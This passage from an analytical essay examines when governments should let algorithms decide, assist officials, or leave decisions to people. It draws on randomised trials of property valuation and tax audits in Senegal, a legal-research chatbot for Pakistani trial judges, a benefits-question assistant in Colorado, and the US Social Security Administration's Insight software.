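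The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would do the job. The agency would adopt the system only if the tests suggested that it improved people's decisions, and would monitor overrides afterwards. In 2022, Green found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together.

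The agency would then publish the report and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations. The leaders who chose the system would have signed the justification for it, which would make it harder to blame a caseworker later.

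The proposal has drawbacks. While an agency gathers evidence, officials continue to decide without the tool and may make more mistakes than they would with it. Laboratory results may also not hold in an office with a backlog. A randomised trial like Colorado's provides better evidence, but because it involves real families, Green's plan would require laboratory tests first.

The Avola study points to a more practical difficulty. The city had already completed an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights and recorded this with a "yes" in its public register. De Troya and colleagues obtained the assessment and found that the city did not track error rates. Asked which measures it used, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A member of staff suggested in an interview that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the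 assessment properly. Under Green's plan, somebody would have to read an answer like the city's and refuse approval.

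## When the machine should decide alone and when officials do better

If an agency cannot show that its reviewers improve on the machine's decisions, it could let the machine decide alone or have officials decide without it. Senegal's tax administration has compared algorithms with its own officials on two tasks. An algorithm valued property in Dakar far more accurately than officials did. But audits of firms chosen by tax inspectors uncovered more evasion than audits of firms selected using a risk score.

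### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax on the rent their property earns or could earn. The administration has no reliable record of rents, because most rental agreements are informal. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports an experiment conducted during a property census, mostly between 2021 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, to one of two valuation methods.

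In 47 neighbourhoods, officials decided what each property was worth. They asked the occupants about the rent, and made their own estimate if nobody could tell them or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other 47, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the number of floors and the type of fence. A formula combined these with the neighbourhood and the building's area, measured from satellite images. The officials did not see the value it produced.

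The researchers also valued the second group of properties with a simpler formula that needed nothing from the officials:

ln(rental value) = α + β ln(built area) + γ(number of floors) + neighbourhood effect.

Value and area are both in logarithms, so β is roughly the percentage by which value rises when area rises by 1%. The number of floors came from expert valuations, but the results held when the researchers left out building height.

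The experts were licensed real-estate assessors, who valued 4,916 properties. Their daily fee is ten times what the government pays the officials, so it cannot send assessors to every house. The researchers used the assessors' values to fit the formulas and to measure errors at 2,289 properties in the census. The officials' valuations were off by an average of about 8.5 million CFA francs a year (roughly $15,000). The formula that used the officials' entries reduced the average error by 45%, and the simpler formula reduced it by 56%.

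This comparison could favour the formulas, since they were fitted to values from the same assessors who provided the benchmark. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore repeated it on properties not used to fit the formulas, and the results hardly changed. Formulas fitted instead to values from surveys of owners and tenants still did better than the officials, but only the difference in the median gap was statistically significant. The assessors' values also matched recorded rents fairly well for properties rented in full (a correlation of 0.74).

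### Who pays

The valuation method changed how the tax burden fell on cheap and expensive properties. The first two rows of the table give the median tax bill as a share of the property's market rent.

| | Tax code | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fifth of properties | 4.4% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
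| Average deviation from the median tax rate | – | 143% | 60% | 46% |

Under the tax code, owners of expensive properties should pay a higher share than others, because people who live in their own homes get a reduction on the first part of the value. The officials reversed this by typically valuing the cheapest properties at 83% of market rent and the most expensive at only 23%.

Bills also depended on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in the size of errors when officials set the values, compared with 9% when they only entered features.

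The main cause seems to have been that the officials knew little about expensive property. They were temporary staff with four days of training. In a survey where nobody could have offered a bribe, the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive property, and their average estimate was 31% of its market rent. They also gave too little weight to size. If one building has twice the area of another and the same recorded features, the assessors' values imply about 43% more rent and the officials' values about 28% more.

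Officials also used private information, but in ways the tax code did not allow. In the photograph exercise, they valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. Many officials thought it unfair to tax retired people. But retired owners in the researchers' survey had, if anything, slightly higher household incomes than other owners, so a discount for retirement would not have targeted poorer households.

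Better valuations raised tax bills much more than they raised revenue. The simpler formula produced 68% more assessed tax than the officials' judgement, but owners paid only 15% more. A separate agency, the treasury, was responsible for collecting the tax, and only about a quarter of owners paid anything.

### Why the officials' entries made the formula worse

In tests where the assessors had entered the features themselves, the fuller formula was off by 31% on average, compared with 35% for the simpler one. In the census, the simpler formula did better because officials entered some features wrongly. The type of exterior wall cladding caused the most trouble, because officials had to choose among six categories that take technical knowledge to tell apart.

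These mistakes accounted for about 1.9 million francs of the fuller formula's average error of 4.7 million. With entries as good as the assessors', its error would have been about 2.7 million, lower than the simpler formula's 3.7 million. An agency that tested both formulas only on experts' entries would have chosen the fuller one, even though the simpler one was more accurate when its own staff made the entries.

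The officials in the experiment never saw a prediction they could override, so it did not test human-AI collaboration in the usual sense. But their own valuations did contain a little useful information that the simpler formula lacked. Adding those valuations to the formula, along with whether the property was rented, raised the share of predictions within 30% of market value from 58% to 63%.

Choosing or training officials better would not have easily closed the gap. The researchers had to drop the worst 39% of officials from the comparison before the rest were statistically indistinguishable from the fuller formula. Neither a fact sheet about property values nor experience in the field improved the officials' estimates.

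### The exception for cheap properties

Both formulas tended to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, by a median of about 24%. The tax bill can rise by a larger percentage. Suppose a family lives in its own house with a market rent of 2 million francs a year. It should pay 3.6% on the first 1.5 million and 8.6% on the rest, a total of 97,000 francs. If a formula values the house 24% too high, the bill rises to about 138,000 francs, or 43% more, because the family pays the higher rate on the whole excess.

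The formulas' errors were still smaller than the officials' on average, even for cheap properties. But officials were less likely to set the value too high, and they came closer to the formula when they had met the owner or the property had a tenant. If the government considers overtaxing a poor household worse than undertaxing it, officials may be the better choice here.

Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest sending officials to the cheapest fifth of properties and using the simpler formula for the rest. The administration would have to predict which properties belong in the cheapest fifth before anyone visited, and the prediction misses 17% of them. Owners of similar cheap houses would also continue to get different bills. This approach would yield 463 francs of assessed tax for each franc spent on valuation, compared with 798 from using the simpler formula for every property and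 133 from having officials value them all.

### Choosing firms to audit

Tax inspectors in Senegal used to choose for themselves which firms to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares their choices with those of a risk score in a trial where each selected about half of the annual audit programme. In a desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's tax returns from the office. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year.

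According to an earlier version of the study, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), a firm's score rose if its tax returns looked unusual compared with those of similar firms or disagreed with other records, such as customs data or government payments to the firm. The researchers did not use machine learning, partly because there were few records of past audits to learn from and partly because they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand.

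Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the algorithm had selected, and those audits detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective than those inspectors had chosen. An earlier abstract from Bachas and colleagues gave the shortfall in detected evasion as 89%, and the 2022 version reported no significant difference in the payments that inspectors demanded. The size of the inspectors' advantage is therefore much less certain than the 47% figure suggests. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026), a World Bank check of the study's code and data, reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. That rules out many calculation errors, but it does not show that the latest method of analysis is the best one.

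A list of audits can bring in less money because it includes the wrong firms or because inspectors don't complete enough of the audits. If inspectors completed 70 of every 100 audits they chose themselves and 53 of every 100 the algorithm chose, the algorithm's list would bring in 24% less even if every completed audit brought in the same amount. The trial compares two ways of choosing audits in an office where inspectors could neglect some cases, so it does not measure the quality of the score alone.

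Firm size may also have mattered. In the 2022 version, the firms that inspectors chose reported 50% to 80% more revenue on average than those the algorithm chose. An audit of a large firm can recover more money than an audit of a small one that hides the same share of its income. The algorithm ranked each firm against comparable firms. This method suits an administration that wants to check firms of every kind, but it is a poor way to find the largest sums.

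Bachas and colleagues estimate that a more advanced algorithm using machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they point to the inspectors' expertise and the limits of the data.

### Why the results differed

Assessors can value a representative sample of houses before anyone sends a tax bill, so the property formulas could draw on thousands of houses whose values were already well estimated. For audits, the administration had results only for firms that inspectors had already judged worth auditing, which is known as the selective labels problem. The designers of the audit score therefore had to base it on international practice instead of fitting it to known cases of evasion.

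The available data are also better suited to valuing property than to choosing which firms to audit. Size and location explain most of the variation in rents in Dakar, and an owner cannot easily hide a building from a satellite. A firm that evades tax chooses what to report in its returns, and outside records that might expose evasion existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 analysis, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to pick firms with detectable evasion where such records existed, and less likely where they did not.

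The audit trial also used inspectors whom Knebelmann and colleagues describe as highly skilled, whereas the census relied on temporary staff who knew little about expensive homes. An inspector may have learned from earlier audits how firms in a particular trade hide their sales, and this private information bears directly on the result. Much of what the census officials learned on their visits was less useful.

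Finally, the administration could print a tax bill from the property formula without an official's agreement, whereas the audit score had no effect until inspectors did weeks or months of work.

Two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because all of them were present at once. Evidence from other countries gives some support to the explanations based on data and follow-up. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used data on Italian sole traders, including past audit results. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. No Italian office carried out the substituted audits, so the estimate shows what better selection could achieve if inspectors followed it.

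In India, machine learning accurately identified firms that existed mainly to issue false invoices, but tax collections did not rise significantly, according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*. Audit teams lacked the resources to follow up, and what the model detected did not always match what the law allowed them to punish. Early results from Paraguay's customs service look better. An algorithm there would raise the share of inspections that find fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by about 70%. At those rates, 300 inspections would find about 219 frauds, compared with 180 from 1,000 inspections now.

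### When to replace, assist or leave officials alone

An agency has a good case for letting a machine decide alone if it can measure the right answer in a representative sample, if recorded facts largely determine that answer, and if officials have little to add. It also needs to test the system on the data it will receive in practice. Dakar met the first three conditions for most properties, and the failure of the fuller formula shows why that test matters.

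Assisting officials makes more sense when they have useful information that the machine lacks and can act on it, as the child protection teams in Colorado did. But information from a machine may not help them. In some of Senegal's desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the score's main warnings and the outside records behind them. In the 2022 version, this made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase the evasion they found.

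Letting officials decide without a machine is reasonable when they are skilled, the data are thin, and nobody can check the machine's output against a reliable answer. Audits of Senegalese firms with no outside records came close to meeting these conditions. The arrangement need not be permanent, because an agency can audit a small random sample of firms every year to learn how well inspectors and algorithms each choose firms. The trial selected 10% of desk audits at random.

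Agencies can also split a single task between the machine and officials. The Italian estimate comes from replacing only inspectors' weakest choices, so they would keep their best cases. In Dakar, the proposal would divide the work by property value.

These conditions overlap with Coglianese and Lai's framework for agencies considering automation, which sets four preconditions. The agency needs the money and expertise to build and oversee the system, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and data that resemble the cases the system will decide. If these are at least roughly in place, the agency should ask whether automation, even if imperfect, would improve on current practice in performing the task, in its effects on the people directly concerned, and in its effects on society.

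The requirement for a precise goal helps to explain the contrast in Senegal. For the property tax, the goal is to estimate the market rent. An audit programme could aim to recover the most money, find the highest rate of evasion, or deter firms that inspectors rarely visit, and each aim would require a different list of firms. The fourth precondition would matter later in Dakar, because a formula fitted to old rents will become less accurate as neighbourhoods change. The administration would then need to pay for new expert valuations.

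The Senegal trials suggest two additions to Coglianese and Lai's preconditions. The first concerns their requirement that data be available. An agency without data may be able to create them at modest cost, as the researchers did in Dakar by paying assessors to value a sample. The second is that an agency needs people who will act on the machine's results, as well as resources for the system itself. The audit score depended on inspectors who preferred other cases.

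### How authority changes effort

The comparison so far has treated the official's performance as fixed, but people may work less if a machine makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices match the employer's aims more closely, but the person can make an effort to find out which choice is best. A person without authority has less reason to make that effort, because the AI may decide differently.

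Suppose a machine is right in 80% of cases. An official with the final say investigates, finds the right answer in 60% of cases, and follows the machine in the other 40%. Together they are right 92% of the time (60 + 0.8 × 40). If the agency gives the final say to the machine, the official stops investigating and accuracy falls to 80%.

A better machine can also make decisions less accurate. If the new machine is right 85% of the time, the official may decide that investigating is hardly worth the effort and find the answer independently in only 20% of cases. Accuracy is then 88% (20 + 0.85 × 80), lower than with the weaker machine. But if the new machine is right 95% of the time, the agency does better to let it decide alone than to have the official work with the weaker machine.

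Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an employer who needs a person's effort is more likely to leave the decision to that person. The employer may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or even choose one that may be biased. Few public agencies could defend to claimants a decision to buy a less accurate system to keep staff alert. Agencies could instead reward effort directly, or stop asking for it in cases where it adds little.

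In the Dakar census, Knebelmann and colleagues found no sign that officials worked less where the formula set the property values. They covered as many properties a day and met as many owners as elsewhere. But valuation was only part of their job; they still had to identify the owners, and their monthly bonus depended partly on how often they succeeded.

Inspectors in the audit trial received no special reward for working on the algorithm's cases, and the law barred the researchers from introducing one. About 80% of tax inspectors said they favoured data-driven selection, yet inspectors were less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm selected. This makes the trial an imperfect test of the model, because inspectors may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen, or may have recognised correctly that some of those cases would yield nothing.

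### Does somebody have to answer for the decision?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give one reason to object to replacing officials even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Officials exercise power that comes from elected representatives, and the public can trust them with it only if somebody is answerable for how they use it. Holding people answerable works because they care about keeping their jobs, getting promoted and staying out of prison, but a machine does not respond to penalties in that way. If an agency treats the machine as the one that decided, responsibility can disappear into what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink".

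They also value the differences between officials. People with different moral outlooks can question an instruction or report wrongdoing, which makes it harder for a government to abuse the civil service. An office that replaces most of its staff with one system loses some of that resistance. In Dakar, though, differences between officials mainly meant that owners of similar homes received different bills. Such differences are more useful when officials judge whether an order is proper than when they estimate a rent.

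Schmitz and Bryson argue that agencies create ethics sinks by designing systems badly. They propose three conditions for using AI, none of which requires a person to make every decision. Lines of human accountability must be clear and just. People who work with the system must be able to check that it works correctly. The system must not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law legitimately or to provide long-term stability. A formula for valuing property could meet these conditions if a named head of the tax administration answered for it and assessors regularly checked a sample of its values.

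A stricter version of the objection is that a person affected by a decision has a right to be heard by someone who can understand their reasons and respond to them. Learning that a senior official is accountable for the software would not satisfy this person.

Coglianese and Lai base their reply on American constitutional law. To decide what procedure a person is due, courts weigh that person's interests, the risk of error, and the cost to the government. A system that makes fewer errors at lower cost should usually pass this test, and they suggest that due process might one day even require such systems. They also point out that nobody expects human officials to explain their thinking completely, and they expect courts to accept a general account of how a system works and what data it uses.

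The comparison with human officials is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection. A general description of a system does not tell a claimant which fact led to a refusal, so the claimant may not know what to dispute. An official can also hear something unexpected and reconsider. Finally, a procedure can be lawful without treating people with the respect they are owed.

How well a machine's decisions can be explained depends on its design. With the simpler property formula, an owner could see the building's area, the number of floors and the effect of the neighbourhood, and could challenge a wrong measurement. An official who relied on instinct might only be able to say that the house looked as if it would rent for that amount. But the formula cannot account for a collapsed ceiling that is invisible from above. Knebelmann and colleagues mention a 2020 ruling in which Spain's Supreme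 Court allowed an individual inspection to override a formula's valuation. A rule like that lets a person consider an owner's unusual circumstances without leaving every valuation to an official.

The case for a human decision is strongest when the law asks for a judgment that no later fact can prove right or wrong, such as how much blame an offender deserves. Nobody can measure the accuracy of such a judgment, so accuracy cannot justify replacing the judge. The case for a human is weaker when the task is estimating a rent. In Dakar, insisting on human valuation would have left owners of the most expensive homes paying a lower tax rate than owners of the cheapest.

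### What taxpayers accept

Knebelmann and colleagues also described both methods to 3,958 property owners and asked which they preferred. About half (50.3%) chose the algorithm for the region as a whole, and 44.5% chose it for their own property. In a separate exercise with a hypothetical tax bill, halving the bill raised owners' willingness to pay by 10.2 percentage points, but whether an algorithm or an official had set it made no significant difference. Willingness to pay rose by 2.9 points when the researchers explained that the algorithm more often gave similar houses similar bills, though this result was significant only at the 10% level.

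Owners' behaviour after the real census fits these answers. Only about 4% of properties led to a visit to the tax office, a complaint or an appeal. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where the formula set the values, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the bill. In the audit trial, however, firms rated audits less positively when the algorithm had selected them, which may reflect how inspectors conducted those audits.

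People who don't mind whether a machine or an official values their property may still object to a machine deciding a prison sentence or the removal of a child. Majority support also does not settle whether an individual has a right to a human decision. In Dakar, the poorest owners were the most likely to want an official. In the cheapest fifth of properties, 63% of owners preferred an official for their own property, compared with 42% in the most expensive fifth. Owners tended to prefer whichever method they expected to give them the lower bill, and an official would usually give the cheapest homes a lower bill.

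## AI assistants in overloaded courts and benefit agencies

The tools discussed so far mostly give an official a number about a case. An assistant built on a language model does part of the official's own work, such as finding the relevant law, summarising a file or drafting a letter. Overloaded offices want such assistants mainly to get through more cases. Researchers have tested them in randomised experiments in Pakistan's trial courts and Colorado's unemployment benefits agency. The experiment in Pakistan found a rise in output, but the one in Colorado found no gain in speed or average quality.

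### An assistant for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. About 1.9 million cases were waiting in its trial courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judiciary using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the program searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best passages, about 20 pages of text. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

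The trial included 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and each group took a course of six evening lectures. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered technology and law but didn't teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

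| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted course | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Mehmood and colleagues report that targeted training increased use fourfold, although the figures in the table imply about six times as many logins and eight times as many prompts. Either way, judges who received the tool without being taught to use it mostly did not use it.

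Before the trial, only about a quarter of judges said they were familiar with language models. In the follow-up survey, even among the judges without JudgeGPT, 55% said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week.

### What the judges asked it to do

The average judge used about 40% of conversations to ask general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The judge used another 17% to improve text they had written, 15% to request new text, and 12% to request statutes or precedents. Targeted training moved judges towards editing and summarising and away from general questions, where a false answer is harder to spot.

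Mehmood and colleagues' conclusion that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker holds for most conversations. But in about 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or draft the opinion, giving it little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

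Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the tool's references and preserve human oversight. Researchers cannot tell from the chat logs how often judges did so, or how often they adopted the tool's answer. A judge who asks the tool for an outcome and then signs it still formally makes the decision, as did the Dutch clerk who pressed a button to accept the computer's decision on a student grant.

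### From trained judges to resolved cases

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district and not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the output of judges with and without the tool. They calculated each district's exposure instead, meaning the share of its judges who had been assigned to the first targeted course, in March 2024. They then examined whether districts with higher exposure had a larger rise in resolved cases that year:

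cases resolved = district effect + year effect + β × (exposure in 2024) + controls.

The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, such as court size, and the year effect removes changes that all districts shared. The coefficient β, estimated at 9,239, is the number of extra cases a district would resolve if exposure rose from none of its judges to all of them. Exposure in the median district was 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the 29,200 that an average district resolves in a year. Judges with the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

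This estimate is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The random draw decided which volunteers got which training, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district whose senior judges were determined to clear the backlog might have sent more judges on the course and also resolved more cases without it. Exposure was unrelated to earlier caseloads and vacancies, and the differences between districts before 2024 were small, but these facts don't rule out a change that began in 2024, the only year of results after the rollout. The number of cases closed nationwide also rose by half that year, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million, and the year effect removes only the part of that rise that all districts shared.

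The exposure measure is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48. If the main regression used the same values, a few districts with impossible figures could have produced the result. Another version of the analysis, which uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges, also finds an increase, but with full controls it is significant only at the 10% level.

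A gain as large as 6.3% is also hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% exposure means four trained judges, each of whom would have to account for about 460 extra resolved cases. Judges who took the targeted course sent roughly 200 prompts each in their first nine months, so each prompt would have to yield more than two extra resolved cases. Judges can reuse a good template many times, and their colleagues may have copied it, but the true gain is probably much smaller.

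Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT yields net savings of $38.50, valuing the extra cases resolved at what it would cost to pay more judges to resolve them. The tool is cheap enough that, by this calculation, it would pay for itself even if the true effect were a tenth as large. The calculation leaves out the cost of any wrong decisions.

### Were the decisions as good?

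The appeal rate fell by about 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, from an average of 19.4. The p-value was 0.08, so the fall could be chance, but there is no sign of the large rise that might have followed if judges had rushed.

Appeal rates are a poor measure of whether decisions are just. People who lose may be unable to afford an appeal, and those who do appeal may be wrong. The share of decisions that higher courts reverse would be more informative, but it will take years to measure.

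The appeal rate can also fall because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a court resolves 1,000 cases and the losing parties appeal in 20 of them. The next year, it has the same number of these cases and appeals, but also resolves 60 uncontested cases that nobody appeals. The rate falls from 20 to 18.9 per 1,000, although no decision has improved.

Mehmood and colleagues also examined opinions the judges had written before and after the course. A language model compared pairs by the same judge without being told which came first. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs from judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% from the group without the tool. This estimate rests on only 259 judges and is imprecise. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model was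 about as reliable as a second lawyer.

But the judges chose which opinions to submit, and neither the model nor the lawyers saw the evidence in the cases. A clear, well-organised judgment may still misreport what a witness said. Language models are good at making an argument read well whether or not it is sound, so good writing is weaker evidence of a good decision once judges draft with AI.

### Questions for benefit claimants in Colorado

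In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. Workers who quit can still qualify if they had a good enough reason, such as caring for a sick relative. When the worker and the employer disagree, or a claim is vague, the adjudicator sends them further questions. Many adjudicators keep their own spreadsheets of standard questions to copy and adapt.

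The assistant suggested topics to ask about and then drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. The agency would not let claimants' data leave its own systems, so the researchers trained a small version of Llama 3, an open model, on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators.

Eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 past claims, using the assistant every other week. This produced 788 drafts. Six members of the agency's quality assurance and management staff then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

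The assistant saved an average of four seconds per draft (p = 0.8). It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex claims adjudicators spent the saved time editing. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the assistant (p = 0.37), but they preferred both to drafts the model wrote alone. Adjudicators using the assistant therefore did better than the model alone but no better than adjudicators working without it, so there was no complementarity. The trial measured the quality of the questions and did not test whether adjudicators then made more accurate benefit decisions.

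All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading as well. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than their colleagues, and they had no backlog and knew that someone would assess the results. An agency that compared its new drafts with its old files could have credited the software with an improvement that people achieved without it.

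The assistant may have reduced differences between adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' drafts below their colleagues' when they worked without the assistant, but the gap disappeared when they used it. That matters to claimants, whose chances should not depend on who handles the file. But the finding is based on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey after the trial.

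Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool would help more during a surge in claims, when agencies have to hire inexperienced staff. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that American states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Nobody has tested the tool during a surge. The trial is also weak evidence about late-2026 models, which are far more capable than the small Llama 3 model it used.

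### The slowest step sets the pace

A better model might still do little for people waiting for a decision. Suppose a court can hear 100 cases a week but can draft only 90 judgments, so it resolves 90 cases. If an AI assistant raises drafting capacity to 150, the court resolves 100, because it cannot hear any more. A 67% increase in drafting capacity has raised output by 11%. Further improvements in drafting will not raise output until the court can hold more hearings.

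The limit is less strict when the same person does both jobs. Suppose a judge spends 25 minutes hearing each case and 15 minutes writing the judgment, and resolves 60 cases in a 40-hour week. If an AI assistant cuts the writing to 9 minutes, the judge can use the time saved for hearings and resolve about 70. Pakistani trial judges hear cases and write their own judgments, and they report spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, so a similar gain is plausible there. The time saved does not help, however, if a witness fails to appear.

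In Colorado, an adjudicator may draft the questions in a few minutes, but collecting the answers can take weeks. Faster drafting therefore saves the adjudicator's time but does little to shorten any one claimant's wait. Better questions could shorten it more. If each round of questions takes ten days and a typical claim needs two rounds, a questionnaire that gets all the facts at once would save the claimant ten days. Magesh and colleagues could not measure this effect because they used past claims and sent no questions to claimants. The assistant did make questionnaires longer, from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. The extra questions could avoid a second round or just give claimants more to answer.

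Sometimes the slowest step in adopting an AI tool happens outside the office that buys it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team collected data and built an early version of the first tool within two months, but needed more than six months to arrange access to additional schools. Both tools remained at or near the pilot stage, partly because schools need somewhere to send the children the tools identify, with qualified staff to see them.

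### More staff or a better model

An agency with a limited budget may have to choose between improving its predictions and helping more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the two mathematically. If a service benefits most of the people who receive it, offering it to two people can do more good than working out which of them would benefit more. In one of the paper's models, expanding a programme that reaches only a small share of the population can be worth more than improving the predictions, no matter how accurate they already are. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agencies that screen people to find those in greatest need, and also concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of the system.

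Suppose 1,000 of a benefits office's 10,000 claimants are about to lose their homes, and staff can interview 500 claimants a month to find them. Of the claimants the current model selects for interviews, 30% are about to lose their homes, so staff find 150 a month.

| Option | Interviews | People found | Extra people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model and staff | 500 | 150 | – |
| Better model (36% of those interviewed are in danger) | 500 | 180 | 30 |
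| More staff (25% of those in the extra interviews are in danger) | 700 | 200 | 50 |

Hiring staff finds more people than using the better model, even though the extra interviews go to claimants with lower scores. If an interview costs $60, 200 extra interviews a month cost $12,000, or $240 for each additional person found. The better model finds 30 more people, so it costs less per additional person if it costs under $7,200 a month.

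The office's first model was worth far more than this improvement. If staff had picked claimants at random, only 10% of those interviewed would have been in danger, so 500 interviews would have found 50 people. The current model finds 100 more, which would have taken another 1,000 interviews at random. Prediction is therefore most valuable when an agency has been choosing almost at random or cannot hire more staff. If the office can afford to rehouse only 150 families, neither a better model nor more interviews will prevent more families from losing their homes.

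### What Social Security built first

Nearly 110,000 applicants for disability benefits died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for the US Social Security Administration to make a final decision on their appeals. The agency now uses software called Insight, which checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, if a draft cites a rule for people over a certain age, Insight can check the rule against the claimant's date of birth.

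This check works only if the date of birth is in a database and the agency has written down which rule applies at which age. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency met these conditions. In the 1990s and 2000s, it moved its case files onto computers. In the mid-2000s, its appeals office replaced free-form notes with an electronic questionnaire, based on a map of about 2,000 possible types of decision. The office also defined a good decision as factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy.

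The questionnaire recorded why the office and the federal courts sent cases back, so managers could see which rules caused the most errors and where. The managers found that nearly all errors were unintentional and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result. The office rewrote unclear guidance and trained staff on the points they most often got wrong.

Much of the improvement came before the AI. Cases completed per staff member rose from 94 in 2009 to 146 in 2013 and 161 in 2017. The appeals office did not fully roll out Insight until late 2017, so the software cannot explain most of the rise. Glaze and colleagues credit performance targets, a reorganised flow of cases and better training, which cut the time a new employee needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. The higher output let managers move about 6% of staff to data analysis and other long-term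 projects, and the agency later spent millions of dollars turning Insight from a prototype into a system for thousands of users.

This is a case history with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each step contributed. The agency's internal studies associate Insight with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluation has been limited. They also say that agencies need not finish such groundwork before trying AI. That point is stronger now that language models can read free-form notes that earlier software could not use. But an agency still needs some record of which decisions were wrong to tell whether a model is helping.

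The appeals office also used a model to predict which waiting claimants were likely to win, and moved their cases forward. This gets money to people who are entitled to it sooner. But if the office completes the same number of cases as before, everyone else waits longer.

### Can AI supply what is missing?

Researchers studying technology in poorer countries have long warned that it tends to amplify existing capacity and intentions and does not replace missing ones. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning with the example of One Laptop per Child, a project that supplied cheap laptops to schools. Many of the laptops went unused or became toys because teachers had no training, the curriculum had not changed, and some schools lacked electricity. Dennison, Jain and colleagues concluded from their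 own interviews about eight AI projects in seven countries that human resources mattered more than technical expertise.

Part of the Pakistani result fits this view. The courts already had judges with the authority to decide cases, a national academy that could train them, and many digitised rulings. Judges who received the tool without targeted training did not use it much.

But the same courts had weak support for research and drafting, and JudgeGPT provided some. If it raised output even modestly, it did part of the work that a law clerk does in a better-funded court. That would show that AI can supply some of what an institution lacks, contrary to the strongest form of the warning. The warning would still apply to other gaps, because JudgeGPT did not hear witnesses or fill vacant judgeships.

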